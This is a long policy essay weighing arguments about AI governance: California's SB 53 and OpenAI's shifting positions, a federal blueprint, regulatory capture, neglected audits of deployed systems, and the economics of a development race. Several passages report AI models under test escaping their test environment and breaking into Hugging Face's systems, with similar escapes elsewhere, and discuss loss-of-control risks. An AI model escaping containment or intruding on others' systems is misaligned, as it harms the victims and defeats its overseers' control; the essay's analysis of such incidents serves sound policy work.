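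Defenders of current AI governance think regulators are mostly right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, because the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training are better defences than restrictions on the model, and most of them existed before AI could write emails.

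General law works best when the cause of a harm is clear, as in a car crash, where investigators can usually trace the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, market pressure arguably failed to protect the public, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

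AI agents create a further problem because the main American law against hacking applies to people who intentionally access computers without permission. When an agent breaks into a computer during a company's test, perhaps nobody intended the break-in. In September 2026, after several such incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should clarify this. Their call for clarification suggests that existing law doesn't clearly settle who is liable.

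### Market incentives

The evidence that markets reward safety comes mainly from self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and think that safety caused much of the difference in their commercial success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, has the best safety record, and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test drivers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and its outcome is still uncertain.

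Four companies are a small sample, and commercial pressure wasn't the only cause in the clearest case. According to the essay, Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation in the self-driving car industry "small but helpful", but they also say that the constant threat of losing a licence restrained the companies. Frontier AI developers in the United States don't face that threat because they don't need a licence.

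They also don't think markets are enough in general. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and garment manufacturers all competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered the consequences and couldn't easily judge the danger in advance. In their account, this kind of competition stops once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. The market argument is therefore a reason to expect light rules to be sufficient in many cases, but a much weaker reason to have no rules.

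### Adding rules in small steps

Legislators who write detailed rules early have to guess what the technology will look like. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk". Some of those uses determine whether a person gets paid, while others only turn scanned forms into text. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not automated" decisions can also accidentally discourage good practice, because a company gains nothing from inventing a form of human oversight that falls in between.

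The American states offer the best example of the gradual approach. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Newsom then convened an expert working group, which advised the state to "trust, but verify", and State Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around its recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

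Other states then copied parts of SB 53 and changed other parts. California added loss of control to the list of catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois followed. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, but Illinois made audits mandatory. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The assessment scheme is voluntary. SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year.

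However, the states have mostly learned from these experiments which rules can pass, without measuring the rules' effects. CSIS observes that the successful bills were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. It calls the measures that everyone accepts a minimum common denominator and doubts that they are enough. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener himself, speaking at a conference in February 2026, thought it was too early to judge SB 53.

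### How OpenAI came to ask for a stronger SB 53

Defenders of gradual rule-making can point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI asked California to make its AI law, SB 53, stricter. News reports described this as a reversal, but they differ on what OpenAI had reversed.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and told Wiener so in a formal letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Its position on SB 53 is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* places OpenAI's opposition in 2024, when the bill in question was SB 1047. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says in its headline and opening that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but later describes the company as fighting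 SB 1047 and not supporting SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

The best evidence is a letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) never names the bill. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the federal testing centre, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything further for the state. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the proposal as a free pass.

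That description is too harsh on the half of the proposal involving the Code, which imposes real duties, some of them stricter than California's. It fits the other half better, because a federal testing agreement was voluntary. The letter shows that OpenAI wanted a way around state rules like those in SB 53, but not that the company formally opposed the bill.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get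 past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. On 9 September, the company added that developers should promptly notify anyone whose systems their models had broken into (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In the same post, Lehane endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before.

On the gradualist view, the system worked much as it should. The July break-in exposed a gap in a new law, and about a month later OpenAI, the company responsible, proposed a way to close it. OpenAI had also learned from the incident. In June it had called for reports of incidents involving *deployed* models, a rule that would not have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the company's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the proposal because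 many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

A request isn't a rule, though, and none of the four bills that Lehane endorsed in September, in the last days of the California legislature's session, would create the monitoring duty, as he describes them. Wiener drew a different lesson, telling Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It would at least have applied before training began, so it would have covered the stage at which things went wrong. If Wiener is right, California had a better option in 2024 and spent two years working back toward it.

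### OpenAI's federal blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national version of the state laws. Under the proposal, Congress would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire outside auditors every year, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure their model weights. The Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks. The proposal also calls for a national effort to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

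Lehane calls this route "reverse federalism" because states agree on common rules first and Congress then adopts them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he credits California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois with outside verification. He also warns states against straying far from this shared core, since a patchwork of laws would confuse people and divert developers' resources. This fits poorly with the argument for experiment, because nobody can learn much by comparing states that all pass nearly the same law.

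The most detailed criticism comes from Khan (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* goes through the blueprint provision by provision and examines what would make it work. Khan's main worry is that if preemption came first, state laws would disappear before the federal system could replace them. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the testing centre might need years to develop its tests and certify assessors.

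The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its evaluation and whistleblowing duties and its liability principle all depend on the term. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents as a warning. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Khan's most serious objection is to the evaluation itself. Every covered model would have to undergo it, but the testing centre could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If the centre missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead. She also asks why private assessors should do work that the government could do itself, when there are only about five frontier companies. Eight days after OpenAI's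 proposal, Anthropic put forward a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

OpenAI partly answers this by proposing that the testing centre take on new duties gradually, with the money and staff for each, and that compulsory evaluation begin only once the agency is ready. But it sets no similar condition for preemption, and a federal framework can take legal effect long before anyone is able to run it. OpenAI deliberately chose not to let the centre block a release. This prevents a single office from deciding which models the public may use, but it also means that nobody outside the company releasing a dangerous model can stop it.

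The blueprint is also weak evidence that governance is already adequate, because OpenAI defends making rules gradually but says the current ones fall short. Lehane wrote in September that frontier companies still largely set their own rules and that the country needed more than voluntary commitments.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, an idea they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. A resilient system can absorb a shock and keep doing its job. The aim is to act before harm occurs so that fewer shocks cause harm and any harm is less severe. They also consider estimating risks in advance, forbidding things as a precaution, and relying on lawsuits afterwards. They think the first two suit AI badly because nobody can work out its risks before people use it. Lawsuits do better, but causation is hard to prove and the threat of liability can deter useful work.

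This reasoning also leads them to reject the kind of cost-benefit test that multiplies a loss by its probability. With no past AI catastrophes to count, experts' guesses differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever guess is right. They sort these into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
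- building the ability to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers
- direct protections such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers
- spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

They expect people with very different views of AI to accept the first three. They acknowledge that the last is a gamble, because open models would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend it cautiously and are ready to change course.

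The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, argues mainly against *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on open models. It argues that rivals can match a leading model within months, so a restriction gains little time and fails completely if the model leaks. The paper favours the approach taken to earlier software that found security holes far faster than any human. Governments left that software freely available, and defenders, who had better access to their own systems, used it to repair them. The paper acknowledges that the change was painful, with a period in which fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

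Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary democratic institutions could handle AI without emergency powers, but neither claims that those institutions are adequate now. Narayanan comes closest in *AI as Normal Technology*, on a slide from a World Bank conference talk, where he answers a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In the May essay, he and Kapoor call the government's record on resilience underwhelming and complain that Washington has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and transparency. After the summer's incidents, they added that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions, that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem, and that AI companies need standards for how they organise themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with the technology,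 provided that companies and governments make the right investments.

### Can the system learn from its mistakes?

Both gradual rule-making and resilience depend on learning from error. For that to work, people have to find out about the errors and be able to recover from them, and the companies that make them have to face consequences serious enough to change their behaviour.

Disclosure is the weakest of these conditions. The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had found an autonomous AI agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, according to Diario TI. The advocacy group ARI had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports,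 tips from staff and the Attorney General's own suspicions to enforce SB 53.

Defenders can reply that companies disclosed a good deal anyway. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days of OpenAI, although California's law did not require it. Whistleblowers have legal protection in California, and OpenAI now supports a duty to notify victims. This is a fair reply, but companies have more reason to be open once a scandal is public, and nobody can count the incidents that stay secret. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting among the policies that governments should adopt whatever they believe about AI, so defenders and critics want much the same reform on this point.

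The defenders have a stronger reply on survivability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations try out new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a model that misreads its instructions will usually fail where the damage is small. They regard the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI that works against its developer's intentions as speculative, meaning that the risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is.

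But the July models reached another company's systems while still under test, before any customer could try them on something minor. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May that an attacker can misuse a model without waiting for slow-moving organisations to adopt it. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at a frontier company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The defenders' evidence covers only errors of the size seen so far. Khan's objection to liability, that a penalty doesn't undo the event, applies to any kind of learning from a much larger error, such as an engineered epidemic.

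Because of its mistake, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In a public post cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. A defender of current governance can argue that these losses hurt OpenAI more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would have.

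OpenAI chose to accept these costs, but a competitor might not. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI ever would. The law adds little pressure. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions in the legislature after lobbying by the technology industry. Narayanan and Kapoor write that steamboat companies and mine owners became safer when the law made them bear the cost of their accidents. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it did not cause. Whether it could make OpenAI pay depends on liability rules that Kapoor and Narayanan say policymakers still need to clarify.

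## The case that governance favours the AI companies

Many critics of AI governance think the lobbying that removed liability from SB 53 was typical. They argue that AI companies shape the rules meant to bind them, and that the resulting institutions study what future models might do while neglecting people AI already affects, such as families scored by a welfare algorithm. These criticisms are linked because the people who choose which problems get attention are also choosing to leave others out.

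David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, makes nearly the opposite charge, that safety-minded companies frighten the public to win rules that would burden their rivals. Both camps use the term "regulatory capture" for their complaint.

### How influence is said to work

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is probably the first systematic study of these channels in American policy on general-purpose AI. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They interviewed two current or former congressional staff, five academics and researchers, six American civil-society experts, and four experts at British and European think tanks. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Interviewees first described what regulation should achieve and what companies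 wanted from it, then picked the most relevant channels from a table of possible ones.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and steer research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release only the helpful ones | 9 |
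| Status | Benefit from deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and events, cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

AI companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider before anyone drafts a bill. They tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or that a country must choose between safety and innovation. They run workshops on which harms matter. An AI ethics researcher complained that the attention to the text and images chatbots produce lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. Companies also offer their own solutions, such as Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, which then become the starting point for everyone else. They prefer to argue about technical details, which a former congressional staffer compared to arguing with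 the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than its critics do.

Lobbying matters more once there is a text to change. Elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations can present their largest members' position as the industry's consensus, and governments often defer to it. One European interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

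The effect of research funding is harder to see because a company can support academics who already sincerely hold a view that suits it. When it endows their professorships and invites them onto advisory boards, officials hear that view more often. Academics who study large models also need computing power, most of which belongs to companies.

Companies know things about their models that governments don't, and they decide what to reveal. Interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers say little about their training data. Officials who lack this knowledge have to rely on others for it. The industry funds some technical posts in Congress, and one former staffer thought that such expertise sometimes made offices less likely to back the most extreme rules. Some officials also go on to work for AI companies. Cédric O, a former French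 digital minister, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act.

The counts show only which channels these experts noticed, not how far any channel changed a law, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The study was also designed to find harmful influence and left out influence that might help the public. Even so, most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried about what might happen next, and most feared weak rules or none at all.

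Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) later tested part of this account in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses' comments cited less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. The finding also fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. The study is good evidence against this channel of influence, but it covers only public comments, the most visible part of the process, and not private meetings.

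Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more alarming conclusion. They list 27 "mechanisms of capture" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 89 of which contained at least one. They want governments to treat the problem as an emergency. But their list includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing law, none of which requires a change in regulation. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The two people who read each article identified no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 before discussing them. The list is useful to anyone investigating a particular law, but the number of instances is a poor measure of how much the industry has captured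 regulation. Birhane and colleagues say that their results can't show whether any of these mechanisms affected regulation.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

A company can also influence the law through its safety research. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how this works as a loop. A company makes the promises in its safety framework credible by describing the tests behind them as scientific, but it also describes the science of testing as new, which makes binding law seem premature. Governments and universities then work to improve the tests, and their involvement gives the voluntary system more authority.

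OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go into developing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same word about California's SB 1047 in 2024, giving it as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has no fuel.

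Other safety and privacy techniques can have a similar effect. In comments on the draft EU AI Act, Google asked the EU to prioritise privacy-protecting methods and said these would make it difficult to provide the direct access to datasets that the draft required. Such methods may protect users, but they also prevent inspectors from examining the data directly. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail or that the companies are insincere.

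This argument has a gap, because the science of testing was immature in 2023 and an expert with no stake could have given the same advice. The voluntary frameworks also did not delay binding law for long. But the companies did supply the model for the state laws. A legislature that starts from the industry's own document will probably add penalties and deadlines, and is less likely to ask whether the document covers the right problems.

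### People whom AI already affects

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks AI governance does not serve the public interest. It says the best-known warnings about AI, whether about technical bias or human extinction, are often remote from people's material lives. It would rather discuss software that sets wages and prices, data centres that use up local water, and the use of AI to cut public services. It describes the dispute as one about "power, not progress". In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, it argues that Washington let the industry's experts lead on testing, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, although that bill covered only a narrow class of models. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that addiction and the loss of skills get little attention when companies help set the priorities for AI safety.

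There is some evidence from Europe that governance favours the AI companies. According to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, written with industry participation, weakened its protections for human rights until they became optional. This evidence is more useful than a count of news articles because it describes changes to a particular text, but it doesn't show who asked for them.

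The most detailed account of neglect concerns poorer countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty from the past decade. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Governments have set up a network of AI safety institutes since 2024, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say these have no mandate to examine systems already in use. The institutes study frontier models and dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

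One of their own audits shows the kind of problem that can go unnoticed. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children so that local offices could find those most at risk. The model predicted whether the state would separate a child from its family, because that was the outcome its developers could predict best. An abused child unknown to the authorities could therefore get a low score.

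The model's main performance figure was 0.94 out of 1. That figure measures how well the model ranks children across all possible cut-off points, and most of the ranking is easy because separation is so rare (about 300 in 100,000 children). At the cut-off that officials used, the model caught 73% of the children whom the state later separated, so it would miss about 80 of those 300. It also scored all 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

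Defenders of current governance argue that general law already covers most harm from AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny below the new institutes, but that most of the countries they studied do not. Courts can sometimes provide that scrutiny, as they did in Buenos Aires after two civil-society groups sued over a facial-recognition system used to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional. Few people can bring such a case, however. Outside audits can also fail, and Amnesty International had to abandon one of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it couldn't get access.

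This is strong evidence of neglect but weak evidence that AI companies caused it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the neglect on a lack of funding, since nobody with influence over these systems has to pay for an audit, not even the development banks and charities that fund many of them. Their organisation carries out such audits, so it would benefit from their remedy. Many of the systems also belong to governments, which have their own reasons to avoid scrutiny. An institute might also concentrate on biological weapons because its government fears them. Both AI companies and the ministries that use the software gain when officials overlook present harms.

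### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Sacks began making his case in May 2025, when he accepted that mass unemployment and an uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate worries but said that Anthropic had an agenda and exaggerated them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was criticising a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues.

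The economic argument is that fixed costs favour large companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit and a start-up can't. In an invented example, a $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so a large company might welcome audits if they replaced lawsuits.

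The state laws in force or about to take effect don't fit this argument well. The start-up in the example would be too small for them to require an audit, and large companies would still face lawsuits under older laws. The Townhall column names Meta as the most exposed competitor, but Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year by its own figures and can afford an auditor. One of Wei's interviewees thought that barriers of this kind hardly mattered in an industry where a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought that AI companies weren't yet seeking protection from competition because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That was in early 2024, and the second reason is now out of date. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026).

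The argument is stronger against proposals that would restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sacks objected to describing Chinese open models as products of intellectual-property theft. He said the description would scare off American developers, and named Thinking Machines and Cursor as companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a rule against open ones would remove cheaper competitors and cost the company almost nothing, whatever the rule's effect on safety.

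An approval body could end up serving private interests even if nobody intended it to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public have to rely on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that other groups could also capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, teachers and doctors might use it to block products that threatened their work, which would hurt the AI companies.

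Wilcox describes Anthropic's influence in much the same terms that left-wing critics use for the whole AI industry. The company hired former Biden administration officials, and one of its early investors helps fund a centre for AI journalism. These links deserve the same scrutiny as Meta's or Google's, but the people who point them out may have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors who would profit from lighter rules.

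In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together and to give outside evaluators desks in their offices. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Amodei also wanted the government to mediate or at least permit the discussions, for antitrust reasons. Sacks told them to go ahead without the government. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the two companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. Insisting on their preferred regulation first, he added, would be "another bid for regulatory capture".

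A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still has good reason not to do so alone, because it would lose customers to competitors that carried on. The antitrust risk is also real, since suits have already been filed against AI companies. A slowdown by the leaders would give the others time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep them out. Elon Musk, who owns one of those competitors, broadly supported Amodei's call, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Sacks's point about evaluators and approval bodies is stronger, because they would keep their power over newcomers long after any slowdown ended.

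### Why a company might support a rule

Companies may support a rule because they think it is good, because it is weak, or because it hurts their rivals. Wei's interviewees suggested all three. A policy analyst thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to copy what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to pay for changes. The last two motives can therefore overlap, because a rule that requires little of large companies can still burden their rivals.

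Public statements can't separate them, because a company will praise safety in every case. Other evidence could.

| Evidence | The company thinks the rule is good | It likes the rule because it is weak | It wants to hurt rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private requests to legislators | Match its public position | Seek narrower duties and lower penalties | Seek duties that fall mainly on others |
| Response to a stricter draft | Supports it if the risk justifies it | Opposes it | Supports it if rivals would pay more |
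| Response to an exemption for small, low-risk developers | Accepts it | Doesn't care | Opposes it |
| Results after several years | Companies behave more safely | Little changes | Fewer competitors, with no matching gain in safety |

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to California fits the second column, because it asked the state to accept commitments the company was already making elsewhere. Its request a year later for new duties to monitor models in training fits the first column better, since OpenAI would have had to carry them out itself, although a company in the middle of a scandal also needs to look responsible. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to let the government block a dangerous model is harder to place, because it could be sincere or aimed at rivals. Sacks says that Amodei has always wanted an approval agency, but in 2024 Amodei warned California against overly prescriptive laws.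 Anthropic may also have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous.

The effect of a rule depends heavily on which companies it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both could improve safety and performance compared with having no rules, partly because each company could then rely on the other to do its share. Weak standards for the specialist alone could make the product less safe. This is only a mathematical model, but it gives a reason to be suspicious of a request reported by Wei's interviewees, that legislators should place duties on the businesses that use AI and spare those that develop it.

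The motive also matters less than the result. If a carmaker with excellent brakes lobbies for a braking standard to embarrass its competitors, fewer people may still die on the roads. To find out whether an AI rule works like that, researchers would need to compare how companies behaved, and how many new competitors appeared, before and after it took effect. They would also need the rule's successive drafts and the private letters asking for changes, to see whether companies weakened it. Those records would show, for example, which companies asked California to take liability out of SB 53 and what they told legislators in return.

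## The case that governance is too weak for the largest risks

A law could be too weak even if no company had influenced it. Some critics accept that present institutions can handle ordinary harms, such as a biased loan decision or a leak of customer data, but expect them to fail against a catastrophe. Nobody could undo such a harm, so institutions that improve by correcting their mistakes would act too late. AI companies are also racing one another, which gives each a reason to continue even if all of them would rather slow down. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies made large parts of this argument themselves.

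### Harm that nobody can undo

Courts and regulators do much of their work after something has gone wrong. For example, when a faulty device injures a patient, the manufacturer pays compensation and the regulator tightens the standard. This approach fails if the harm is large enough. Even a company as valuable as Anthropic couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a much smaller one that would also bankrupt it. And if people lost control of AI systems that could resist correction, they might never get the chance to write a better rule.

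Irreversibility is also a reason to wait for better information, because a legislature can lift a delay on a safe model but can't take back a decision to allow a catastrophic one. This reason isn't decisive, since delay does permanent harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. So critics also have to show that the catastrophe would be far worse than the delay and that people would use the extra time well.

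Amodei thinks extra time for research has only recently become useful. In 2023, models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His main example of this misbehavior is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A society could recover from that, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if models become more powerful without better safeguards.

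Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar but more tentative view. It told the government that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this.

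Lawmakers may also be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a law took a year to pass, models could complete tasks about eight times as long by the time it took effect.

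### Why each company races

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented payoffs below measure how well each company does by its own standards, with A's payoff first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore gains 1 by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company still gains 1 by breaking it.

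If a regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any company that races, racing alone now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Racing against a racing competitor yields 0.5, less than the 1 from slowing down alone. So each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect, while a smaller one reduces the payoff from racing but doesn't stop it. The company also has to expect the penalty, so if the regulator catches only half of those who race, the penalty must be more than 2.

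Real companies face this choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier. Each could slow down for as long as the other does, and race permanently once the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as much as the gain when *d* is a half or more. But a company that expects the next round to settle the contest, because its AI will then build ever better successors, has little reason to care about later rounds. Each company also has to be able to tell whether the other has cheated.

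The payoffs in the table may be wrong. Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" implies that slowing down has a higher payoff than the table shows. In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He wrote that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If rewards from recruits and customers raised the payoff for caution by more than 1, they would work as well as a penalty. Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI suspended some training after the July break-in, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

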